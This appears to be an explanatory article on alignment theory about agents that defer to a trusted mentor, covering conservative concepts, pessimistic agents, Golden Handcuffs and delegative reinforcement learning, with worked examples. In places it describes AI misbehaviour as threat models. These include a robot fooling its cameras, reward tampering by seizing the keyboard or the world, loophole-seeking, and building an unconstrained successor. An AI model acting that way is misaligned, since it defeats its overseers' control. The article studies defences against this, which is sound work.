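# Agents that ask for help when uncertain: pessimism, delegation and conservative concepts in AI alignment theory

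## Irreversible mistakes and Yudkowsky's conservative concepts

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, an agent that asks for help is a learning program that hands a decision to a trusted person or program when it cannot tell whether its own choice would be safe. Researchers proposed such agents because reinforcement learning, the standard way for a program to learn how to act, works by trial and error. The program takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that led to high rewards. This works when errors do little harm, but it fails when a single error can do damage that no later learning repairs. Work on the problem runs from an informal proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2016 to mathematical treatments such as Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and the pessimistic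 agent of Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020), with follow-up work up to 2026.

### The two-action trap

Kosoy explains the difficulty with a simple environment in which the agent has two actions, a and b. In this environment, the a-safe world, the agent receives a reward of 1 each round as long as it takes a. If it ever takes b, it moves permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. A second environment, the b-safe world, is identical except that a and b are swapped.

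Before its first action the agent has observed nothing, so it must choose that action the same way in both worlds. Suppose it picks a with probability $p$. Its first action then ruins it with probability $1-p$ in the a-safe world and $p$ in the b-safe world. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one is $1/2$ or more, and over $n$ rounds the agent loses at least $n/2$ on average in one of the worlds. Tossing a coin loses $n/2$ on average in both. Always choosing a loses nothing in the a-safe world and $n$ in the b-safe world. A better learning method doesn't help, because the whole loss comes from a choice made before the agent has any evidence.

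Theorists measure this loss as *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark. Kosoy compares the agent with the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for the environment. Others compare it with the person or program that helps it. An agent counts as having learned its environment if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In the example, regret grows in proportion to $n$. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover the lost long-run reward.

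An agent that runs forever could collect unlimited reward, so Kosoy weights the reward $n$ rounds ahead by $\gamma^n$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and rescales the sum:

$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent in effect plans about a hundred rounds ahead, and with $\gamma = 0.999$ about a thousand. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, a mistake that wastes only a few rounds becomes negligible, while the loss from the trap stays the same. Kosoy uses this difference in the formal definition, under which an action avoids traps if it preserves the highest attainable value in the limit.

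A Bayesian agent represents the same predicament with probabilities. Each of the two worlds is a *world-model*, a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the chosen action. The agent starts with a *prior*, a weight on each world-model (say one half each), and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a *posterior* as data come in. One round would be enough to identify the world here, because a reward of 1 after action a raises the weight of the a-safe world to 1. But the agent needs a safe way to get that observation.

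A *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that can choose an action for the agent, can supply it. Kosoy calls the mentor an "advisor". To *defer* is to let the mentor choose the present action, which papers also call querying, delegating or asking for help. If the agent defers on the first round and the mentor takes action a, the agent sees the reward and never has to ask again. This depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If action a gives reward 1 for a hundred rounds and then turns fatal, an agent that considers only the two worlds will be certain of a false hypothesis after one round.

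Learning theorists usually avoid the problem instead of solving it. Many assume that the environment has no traps, often by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others divide time into episodes and either return the agent to the starting state after each one or judge each episode while taking the damage from earlier episodes as given. If earlier damage is taken as given, an agent can wreck itself in the third episode and still have a good regret bound. Kosoy notes that algorithms built to satisfy such bounds over broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. Such algorithms are poorly suited to controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, at least when no simulation is accurate enough to train them in.

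### Exploration without a mentor

Regret counts all the agent's losses since the beginning, including those from traps, but trial and error might meet a less demanding standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined a much weaker one called asymptotic optimality. It requires that, in every environment with computable probabilities, the value of the agent's behaviour approach the best value attainable *from its current situation*. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets this standard if nothing it could do would get it out.

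Even so, meeting this demand is dangerous, because the agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that it tries some course only $n$ times in such a situation. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly until the next try, and after that try gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so it would never make that try in the second one either and would miss the reward forever, which contradicts the guarantee. If one of these courses destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of surviving $k$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows.

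The theorem leaves one other possibility, that destruction eventually becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world could lose the means of destroying itself only by losing much of its other capacity too. They also need a "No Heaven" assumption, which says that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum. Without it, an agent could reach near-maximal value and safely stop exploring.

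The theorem does not apply to a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward under its posterior, since the agent may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. But such an agent is not guaranteed to become optimal eventually, and it isn't especially cautious at the start. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other may or may not give 1. Trying the uncertain action once, at the outset, has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent must explore early. In a world with traps, that early exploration could be fatal. If the agent tries the uncertain action at round 100 and gets nothing, further tries are no longer worth the reward it would give up.

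Kosoy concludes that only prior knowledge of the environment can help, and that a human in the loop is a more attractive way to supply it than a written specification, because human knowledge is complex and partly intuitive. Kosoy credits this setting, under its older name "ask for help", to a 1997 work by Jeffery Clouse, though Clouse's dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, is catalogued under 1996. Cohen and colleagues present an agent of this type, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often the more it expects to learn from doing so. They prove that in the limit Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and its probability of deferring goes to zero, assuming that its hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's policy. They also list older rules, under which some agents ask for help when their best and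 worst options look about equally good, some when a low reward is likely, and some when no familiar state resembles the present one.

### Conservative concepts

Yudkowsky's proposal also relies on resemblance to familiar cases, although he applied it to the agent's goal before its actions. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, the explanatory website where he published much of his alignment work, poses the problem of finding a simple rule that fits the known positive examples and admits as few other cases as possible. The idea dates from March 2016 at the latest. Yudkowsky (2016) summarised it in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, in a list first posted on 15 March, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed its main example in a comment on 19 March (Christiano, 2016). The list concerns an advanced AI that carries out limited jobs for a user,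 such as painting all the cars on Earth pink, and then stops.

Suppose a person has a category of numbers in mind and answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. Four candidate rules fit all seven answers:

| Rule | How many numbers it admits | Admitted beyond the examples |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Infinitely many, −1 and $9^{999}$ included |
| Odd numbers between 3 and 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
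| Primes between 3 and 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | None |

A learner that optimizes only for simplicity settles on "all odd numbers" and will accept $9^{999}$, which has little in common with 3 or 19 apart from being odd. A list of the four numbers accepts the fewest, but Yudkowsky rules it out as not simple. Either of the middle rules would do, and he ranks the primes as slightly more complicated and more conservative. Emma Borhanian, commenting on Yudkowsky's list, doubted this ordering because, with so few examples, defining "prime" might well take more words than naming the four numbers. Simplicity depends on the language in which the learner writes its rules, and Yudkowsky didn't say how much simplicity to give up for a narrower rule.

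The burrito problem applies the idea to physical goals. A user shows the AI five burritos and five other things, and wants a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. A rule that merely separates the examples need not exclude poison, because none of the rejected items contained any. The user could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it negative, but the AI may still not learn to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine-131. Yudkowsky hoped that with a conservative rule, the user could show positive examples that happen not to be poisonous and leave most of these hazards unnamed, since a poisoned burrito would differ from every approved one. The rule must still allow a burrito that is not a molecular copy of one of the first five.

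Yudkowsky made only modest claims for conservative concepts. An old proposal was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. The standard objection is that the simplest rule fitting those examples would also fit tiny molecular smiley faces, which an AI could make in far greater numbers. A conservative rule might admit only smiles on the faces of actual humans experiencing pleasure. Under such a rule, Yudkowsky imagined the AI administering heroin, an existing drug, and breeding more humans by ordinary pregnancy. He thought this was closer to the intended goal but did not call it a solution.

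The safety of a conservative rule also depends on what it classifies. Two burritos can produce identical camera images when only one is poisonous, so a conservative rule about images would admit both. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the rule to classify the causes of the AI's sensory data, as represented in its model of the world. Christiano, in another comment on the list, relayed a real case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, in which a robot positioned a block so that it looked to the cameras as if it were in a slot when it was actually far away. He thought that data on the robot's joint positions had fixed the problem. Taylor et al. (2016), a group that included Yudkowsky, doubted that adding ever more sensors would work for highly capable systems. A rule about causes is still limited by the AI's model, and it cannot exclude poisonous burritos if the model has no variable for toxicity.

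*Conservative planning* applies the same preference to the AI's methods. To make a burrito, the AI would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build nanomachines to assemble it. In Yudkowsky's other example, an AI in a video game could fly, but it stays on the ground to move a box across the room, like the human players it has watched. He intended conservative planning as a backstop for other safety measures, not as a way to cripple the AI. If a limit on side effects had a loophole, for example, the AI would not automatically take stars apart to get more car paint.

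An unusual plan is sometimes better. If a nanomachine would make the burrito with fewer side effects than any other method, the AI could flag that step as non-conservative and show it to the user before acting. This is close to deferring to a mentor, except that the user judges a step the AI has proposed, while a mentor chooses and takes the action. Cohen and colleagues prefer a human veto where people can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes least with the agent. But they believe that in many complex environments, some very dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a mentor would never take them, yet would also fail to recognise them as dangerous. Nanomachine plans seem to be of this kind.

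### Objections to conservatism

Yudkowsky himself raised the most worrying problem. If safety depends on conservatism, the definition of "conservative" must have no loopholes, and a powerful AI will in effect search for one, because it looks within the permitted set for whichever member scores best on some other criterion, such as cost. Even a narrow set may contain a dangerous member, and a stronger search is more likely to select it. Nobody can inspect every permissible burrito the way anyone can inspect the three new numbers that "primes between 3 and 19" lets in.

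Yudkowsky suggested two remedies. One is to use conservatism only to flag unusual steps and results for the user, which brings back the ordinary weaknesses of human checking. The other is a stricter definition that treats a case as exceptional if it is the only conservative case with the special property being searched for. The cheapest possible burrito would then be suspicious because it is the cheapest. But any event the AI plans has at least one special property, which is that the AI planned it, and Yudkowsky saw that this might cause problems for the definition.

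Commenters on the Arbital article questioned whether the idea was new. One asked whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false positives (accepting things it should reject). Yudkowsky answered that every classifier is in some sense meant to do that. He was concerned about training data that are ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. In that case, he argued, the AI lacks the information to work out what the user meant and does best to stay very close to the approved examples. A later commenter nevertheless wrote the proposal as a standard training objective, with a hundredfold weight on false positives and a reward for simplicity.

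The number example suggests that Yudkowsky was right about this. If the learner counts false positives only on its labelled examples, "all odd numbers" has none, so even a hundredfold penalty adds nothing and the simplicity term still selects that rule. A conservative learner has to count the unlabelled cases that a rule accepts instead.

The later commenter's stronger suggestion, to which Yudkowsky did not reply, was that if conservative concepts differ from ordinary classifiers at all, the difference should involve detecting ambiguity and "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. Li, Littman and Walsh designed this framework in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) for settings such as reinforcement learning, where the learner's own exploration affects which examples it sees. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs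 a symbol for "I don't know", and a person can supply the answer. The theory is about learners that make no errors when they answer and that ask only a limited number of times. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) connects this to the commenters' heavy penalty: if the learner sees the correct label every round, KWIK is the special case in which the penalty is infinite for a wrong answer and finite for a refusal to answer.

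Suppose a KWIK learner's hypotheses are the four number rules. It answers yes to 13 and no to 8, since the rules agree on both. It asks about 7, which the bare list excludes and the other rules admit. Taylor et al. suggested that the conservative concept could be defined as the set of unambiguously positive cases. With all four rules, that set is 3, 5, 13 and 19, so the AI could make nothing new until the user had answered more questions. Without the bare list, the set would be the primes from 3 to 19. KWIK therefore gives conservatism a precise form, but Borhanian's question remains, because how conservative the result is depends entirely on which hypotheses the learner starts with.

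KWIK learning can also require a very large number of examples. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a worst case in which the learner looks for a single positive case among $2^n$ possibilities and cannot be sure which it is until it has seen $2^n - 1$ examples. For $n = 20$, that is more than a million questions. In 2016, Taylor et al. knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones. The framework also needs realizability, because agreement among hypotheses is little evidence that a prediction is correct if all of them are wrong.

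In a comment on the list of open problems, posted on 19 March 2016, Christiano raised a different objection to the proposal. He felt hopeless about getting an AI to extend "burrito" to new cases as people intend, but he distinguished this from defining a burrito as whatever some actual burrito-identifier would accept given enough time. If such an identifier gave the rewards, he argued, an AI able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would use it anyway, because producing definite burritos earns reward, and special work on conservatism would be unnecessary. Yudkowsky said he had trouble following the argument and asked whether it assumed a judge that the AI could not tamper with and that no unknown poison could fool. Christiano replied that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito-maker, and that this was feasible because the judge need check only about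 1% of cases and could use fifty times the resources. He called finding a strategy by which the judge wins the biggest open problem for his approach, so his argument makes conservatism redundant only if that problem is solved.

Christiano also pointed out that a conservative agent is at a significant disadvantage compared with one that lacks its restrictions. Stuart Armstrong's later work takes the opposite approach for a related reason. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, describes the aim as extending a concept sensibly to new situations, such as deciding whether an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. A conservative AI would either decline to make that combination or ask about it.

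Yudkowsky gave no algorithm, formal definition or theorem for his proposal, and therefore no bound on how often a conservative AI would err or have to consult its user. Taylor et al. tried to turn the idea into a research problem with the example of an AI that sees 10,000 screwdrivers and should then make a fairly average one. It should not make a tiny screwdriver because that is cheap to produce, or make nothing because it can't match an example exactly. They could not say what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether such concepts "are a natural kind".

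## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) precisely defined a conservative agent and proved theorems about its safety. The agent plans for the worst case among the world-models it still considers plausible, and it defers to its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst case. It has no measure of how unusual a plan is and no list of outcomes to avoid.

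The agent starts with a countable set of world-models whose predictions may depend on the whole history, so the theorems don't require any state to recur or any mistake to be reversible. It also has a countable set of mentor-models, each a guess at the mentor's policy. The theorems assume realizability: the true environment is one of the world-models and, for the performance results, the mentor's policy is one of the mentor-models.

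### How the agent decides

At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds the *pessimism level* $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. Call the resulting set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$. For each policy $\pi$ and each model $\nu$ in the set, $V_\nu^\pi$ is the discounted reward the agent expects from now on. The agent judges a policy by its lowest value in the set and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest:

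$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. The pessimistic value is the worst-case value of the chosen policy. Raising $\beta$ adds less probable models, so the agent considers more ways a plan could go wrong.

Suppose that only the next reward counts and that the agent has three models and two actions:

| Action | Model 1 (weight 0.90) | Model 2 (0.08) | Model 3 (0.02) | Worst case at β = 0.95 | Worst case at β = 0.99 |
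|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At $\beta = 0.95$ the first two models are enough, since their weights sum to 0.98, and the agent picks A. At $\beta = 0.99$ it needs all three and picks B. An agent that maximised expected reward would choose A in both cases, because A is worth 0.882 on average.

Before acting, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the result exceeds the pessimistic value plus positive random noise. It also defers whenever the pessimistic value is 0, which means every policy might earn nothing.

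When $\beta = 0.99$, the noise is uniform between 0 and 2, and the mentor is known to pick A, the agent has a 0.98 probability of drawing one of the first two models. In both, the mentor earns 0.4 more than the pessimistic value of 0.5. The noise is below 0.4 with probability 0.2, so the agent defers with probability 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.2. On average, the first deferral comes after about five steps. If the mentor then takes A and receives 0.9, the third model's prediction is false and its weight drops to 0. From then on, the agent takes A itself. At $\beta = 0.95$, the agent never defers, because the mentor earns no more than 0.9 in any model it could draw.

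### Performance in the limit

Cohen and Hutter prove that for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring tends to 0. Roughly, as long as the mentor looks better, the agent keeps deferring with at least some fixed probability, and so keeps learning where the mentor's behaviour leads. Its top models come to predict the next step of that behaviour correctly, then the next two steps, and so on. Any advantage the mentor still has must therefore lie further and further in the future, where discounting shrinks it to zero. As with asymptotic optimality, both policies' values are measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap need only do as well as the mentor would from there.

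Cohen announced the agent on the AI Alignment Forum, in a post with the same title as the paper (michaelcohen, 2020). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a summary for his Alignment Newsletter, in which he wrote that the agent queries the mentor "finitely many times". This is stronger than the theorem. If the probability of deferring at step $t$ were $1/t$, it would tend to 0, but the expected number of deferrals would still grow without limit. The proof shows only that the pessimistic value is 0 finitely often, and it assumes that the real rewards stay above some positive minimum. There is also no bound on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level. Cohen and Hutter wanted one, but traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general.

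### The precedent theorem

The safety theorem concerns *unprecedented events*, which are events defined on the history of interaction that have not yet happened in it. Under the theorem, for any event $E$ of limited complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make $E$ happen for the first time. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is. For Cohen's example, "Everyone is probably about to be dead", the designers need only an upper limit on how hard the event is to compute.

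The proof compares the true environment $\mu$ with a model $\mu_E$ that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until $E$ happens, every observation is equally likely under both, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$, where $w$ is the prior.

If the posterior weight of $\mu_E$ is more than $1-\beta$, the other models together weigh less than $\beta$, so the agent has to include $\mu_E in its set. Every policy that would cause $E$ with its next action then has a worst case of 0. The agent therefore doesn't cause $E$, because it chooses a policy with a positive worst case if there is one and defers otherwise.

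This can fail only if bad luck in the observations drives the weight of the truth too low. A standard inequality from probability theory, due to Doob, limits that risk: the chance that the truth's weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ first, over its whole lifetime, is therefore at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

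The denominator is the prior weight of the doomed copy. If it is $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion, a failure chance of 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-11}$. That weight is generous, because under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit of a program's length, the program would have to describe the world and the event together in less than four bytes. Each further bit halves the permitted $1-\beta$. But the same $\beta$ works for many events at once, because the guarantee can fail only if the weight of the true model falls too low. If that weight stays high enough for one event, it is high enough for every event with an equal or larger $c_E$.

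The limit on complexity ensures that the agent has the doomed copy, $\mu_E$, among its hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter let the agent consider every world-model that runs within some budget of time and memory, so $\mu_E$ must stay within that budget while checking at each step whether $E$ has happened.

Delayed effects are harder to cover. The theorem is about the action that completes $E$. An action that leads to $E$ a year later belongs to a different event, "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause $E$ with probability at least $p$". Cohen points out that the theorem also applies to this event, but that the event may not be in the same complexity class. To recognise it, a program has to predict the consequences of actions, which can take far more computation than noticing that $E$ has occurred.

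The protection also ends the first time $E$ happens and the reward stays positive, even if the mentor caused $E$ by accident. This refutes the doomed copy, so the agent can then cause $E$ whenever it expects more reward from doing so.

Cohen and Hutter say they wondered whether an extremely pessimistic agent would behave just like its mentor. They prove that, as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can check this within the budget. But a coin-flip example shows that the two can still be told apart. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. The agent must match that average in the limit, and whatever $\beta$ is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer trying to tell whether the choices come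 from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will, with probability 1, become 99% certain that the coin is not fair.

The precedent theorem applies to the observer becoming certain, because that is also a simple event. Together, the two theorems imply that at high $\beta$ the mentor usually makes the toss that convinces the observer. This is harmless with coins, but it weakens the assumption that a trusted mentor will not cause a catastrophe. The mentor has to be safe in situations the agent has created, including ones where an ordinary action is the last step towards disaster.

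### Whether a safe agent would be useful

Cohen himself raised the main practical objection. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and he was almost certain that it would be less likely to outperform a human. He did not know how useful the agent would be at a $\beta$ that people could confidently call safe. Shah went further, writing that such an agent may end up always deferring. He compared pessimism with impact measures, which penalise an AI for large effects of any kind. He doubted that a method with no knowledge of human values could both exclude every catastrophe and replace other AI techniques.

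Taken literally, "always" contradicts the theorem that the probability of deferring tends to 0. But the theorem gives no time scale, so the agent might defer for longer than anyone would wait. The doomed copies of harmless events are also a reason to expect long deferral. A high $\beta$ keeps them in the set too, so the agent waits for the mentor to go first with harmless novelties as much as with dangerous ones.

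The paper partly answers this. If the mentor takes the first $N$ actions and the agent uses the resulting posterior as its new prior, the weight of the truth, $w(\mu)$, can become quite large, which improves the bound. But the mentor's data don't change the other factor, $c_E$, because nothing in them distinguishes the true environment from its doomed copy. If the $2^{-30}$ above is the product of $w(\mu) = 2^{-10}$ and $c_E = 2^{-20}$, even perfect knowledge of the environment only relaxes the required $1-\beta$ from about $10^{-11}$ to about $10^{-8}$.

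Cohen also argues that a much lower $\beta$ might prevent reward tampering, in which an agent seizes control of whatever produces its reward. Suppose an operator types in the rewards. The agent might have one model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another in which it depends on which keys someone presses. Under the second model, the best plan is to take control of the keyboard, by taking over the world if necessary. A pessimistic agent that includes the first model in its set will give this plan a low worst-case value, because under that model the plan leaves the operators dissatisfied. If the first model has a weight of 0.3, a $\beta$ of 0.7 is enough to include it. A $\beta$ of 0.7 is more plausible than one within $10^{-11}$ of 1, but the argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter.

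Cohen and Hutter are similarly tentative about whether the agent could surpass a human mentor. They suggest that a 99% pessimistic agent should exploit any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain, and that people often overlook such patterns. This is a reasonable argument that the agent would be useful at $\beta = 0.99$, but it provides little evidence about its usefulness at the levels of pessimism that the precedent theorem requires for complicated events.

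### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026 Aram Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a successor called Golden Handcuffs, in which the agent maximises expected reward over all its hypotheses instead of worst-case reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number chosen by the designers. Having seen only good rewards so far, the agent has a lot to lose from a novel scheme that might lead to $-L$.

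If the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below, an override hands control to a mentor, who chooses the action. With $L = 99$, a 2% chance of receiving −99 forever and a 98% chance of receiving 1 forever give an expected value of 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, which is just low enough to trigger the override. With a larger $L$, a smaller chance of receiving $-L$ forever is enough.

The agent also explores by handing control to a mentor at random times. At step $t$ it starts such a rollout with probability $t^{-1/3}$, picks a mentor from the one or more available, and lets that mentor act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The share of time spent on rollouts tends to 0, but slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a rollout at the millionth step lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts for only about 100 steps between rollouts, so mentors still choose most of the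 actions. By step $10^{12}$, rollouts take up less than 5% of the time.

In return, Golden Handcuffs bounds how quickly its agent catches up with its mentors, which the 2020 result did not. The agent's shortfall at each step is the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds its own, or 0 if the agent is ahead. The expected sum of squared shortfalls over the first $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\log T$, so the average per step goes to 0. The theorem covers only mentors that the rollouts select with at least some fixed probability. Like the 2020 result, it compares agent and mentor from the agent's current situation, and so avoids the usual impossibility result for regret.

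The expected number of safety overrides over the agent's lifetime is also finite, at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$. With $L = 99$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w(\mu) = 2^{-30}$, the bound is about 206,000 steps.

For safety, the agent uses a universal prior, which covers every environment that a computer program can generate and gives shorter programs more weight. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event $E$. If

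$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own policy never triggers $E$ before a mentor has done so. The proof again uses doomed copies. Some programs reproduce everything the agent has seen, wait for $E$, and then give $-L$ forever. When $E$ first happens, these programs always have at least a certain share of the agent's belief, which depends on $K(E)$ and not on what the agent has observed. A large enough $L$ turns that share into an expected value below −1, so the agent would have yielded to a mentor before choosing such an action.

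This improves on the 2020 theorem in three ways. The guarantee has no failure probability, since the argument does not depend on the true environment keeping its weight. The event $E$ can be anything a program can decide, however long the program takes. The protection can also continue after $E$ has occurred. If $L$ is a hundred times the required minimum, the agent's policy will not be responsible for any of the first nine occurrences, even if mentors have caused some of them.

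More complex events still require more extreme parameters, though. For a 30-bit event, $L$ must exceed a billion even before counting the constant $C$, and each extra bit doubles it, just as each extra bit halved $1-\beta$ for the earlier agent. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that their agent cannot tell good novelties from bad ones. If some simple event marks a level of performance that no mentor can reach, the guarantee keeps the agent from reaching it too. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show they are safe, and note that each mentor has to avoid catastrophe from whatever situation the agent's earlier actions have created. Another danger is that the agent builds a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the new one.

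The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, so a working version needs an approximate predictor. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) examined how accurate that predictor must be for the override to work. Suwandi used a simplified setting with a fixed time horizon and exact planning, in which the exact and approximate models differ by at most $b$ in the probability they give to any course of events. The two versions are guaranteed to make the same decision about deferring only when the ideal value is more than $(L+1)b$ away from the threshold. This margin is 1 when $L = 99$ and $b = 0.01$, and keeping it at 1 when $L$ is a billion requires $b$ to be about one in a billion. Raising the threshold by $(L+1)b$ ensures that the approximate agent defers whenever the ideal agent would, but also causes extra deferrals. Suwandi cautions that this does not prove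 a larger $L$ makes a real agent less safe, because $L$ also changes the agent's values and choices.

Even if an approximate agent always agreed with the ideal agent about when to defer, it could still perform much worse. In Suwandi's counterexample, there are two equally likely tasks. The first action gives a reward of 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, and the second action does the reverse. The ideal agent is indifferent and happens to take the first action. An approximate model that slightly overrates the second action takes the second. Neither agent defers, but in the first task the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate agent always fails, however small the error. A practical version of the agent therefore also needs a guarantee about the actions it takes between overrides. The example does not contradict the Golden Handcuffs theorem, which concerns the exact agent.

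## Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter proved only that their agent eventually does as well as its mentor. Kosoy used a higher standard, the best policy for the environment, and bounded her agent's regret relative to it, even in environments with traps. But her theorem requires a much simpler setting, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and a mentor who never makes a fatal mistake.

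### From the best action to a merely safe one

Kosoy first studied the problem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the agent cannot see its rewards and has to infer them from what the mentor does. This requires a strong assumption about the mentor, who must always be more likely to take the best action than any other and extremely unlikely to take a fatal one.

In Kosoy's example, one action leads to a trap, one gives a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The mentor almost never takes the fatal action, but takes the useless one nearly as often as the good one, so an agent that always deferred to the mentor would collect only about half the available reward. Kosoy's agent defers for a while, then sticks to the action the mentor chose most often. If it plans about $t$ rounds ahead, it defers on the order of $t^{2/3}$ times.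 For a horizon of a million rounds, that is about 10,000 deferrals, roughly the number needed to detect a 1% preference in the mentor's choices.

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, then let the agent see its rewards, which allows a far less competent mentor. The 2019 paper uses this version. It calls a mentor *ε-sane* if two conditions hold in every state of the environment:

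- the mentor never takes an action that enters a trap;
- the mentor takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

"Long-run optimal" means optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. With ε = 0.01, the mentor can waste almost 99% of its moves, as long as none of them is fatal.

### The algorithm

The agent starts with $N$ equally weighted hypotheses. Each one pairs a world-model with a guess at the mentor's policy, and in each pair the mentor is ε-sane for that world. The agent knows how much reward each state gives, but not where its actions lead. It then repeats these steps:

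1. Draw a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the weights, and adopt its best policy for the next $T$ rounds.
2. On each round, look up the action that this policy recommends. If the mentor has some chance of taking that action under every surviving hypothesis, take it. Otherwise defer.
3. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a deferral, the mentor's action.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

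If step 4 removes the hypothesis that the agent is following, then for the rest of the $T$ rounds the agent takes any action that passes the test in step 2, and defers when no action passes.

Sampling a hypothesis and acting on it for a while is a standard method called posterior sampling. Kosoy adds the test in step 2, which guards against traps indirectly, by relying on the mentor. If the true hypothesis hasn't been ruled out, any action that passes the test is one the real mentor might take, and a sane mentor takes no fatal actions.

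In the two-action trap, a sane mentor always takes *a* in the *a*-safe world and always takes *b* in the *b*-safe world. Suppose the agent draws the *a*-safe hypothesis. Its policy recommends *a*, but the mentor would never take *a* under the *b*-safe hypothesis, so the agent defers. If the mentor takes *a*, the weight of the *b*-safe hypothesis drops to 0, and the agent takes *a* by itself from then on. The agent would also have deferred if it had drawn the *b*-safe hypothesis. It can identify the world from the mentor's choice, without seeing the reward.

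That mentor already acts perfectly, so the agent can at best equal it. But suppose there are ten slot machines, of which one always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. No machine is a trap, so a mentor who picks at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. This mentor earns 0.1 a round on average, and so would an agent that always deferred. If the ten hypotheses of Kosoy's agent differ only in which machine pays, every machine is safe under all of them, so the agent never defers. It plays the machine that pays under each hypothesis it samples, and soon finds the one that actually pays.

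The agent can act alone in a state where it has never watched the mentor, as long as the mentor might take the same action there under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out. Kosoy's bound therefore depends on the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states.

### The regret bound

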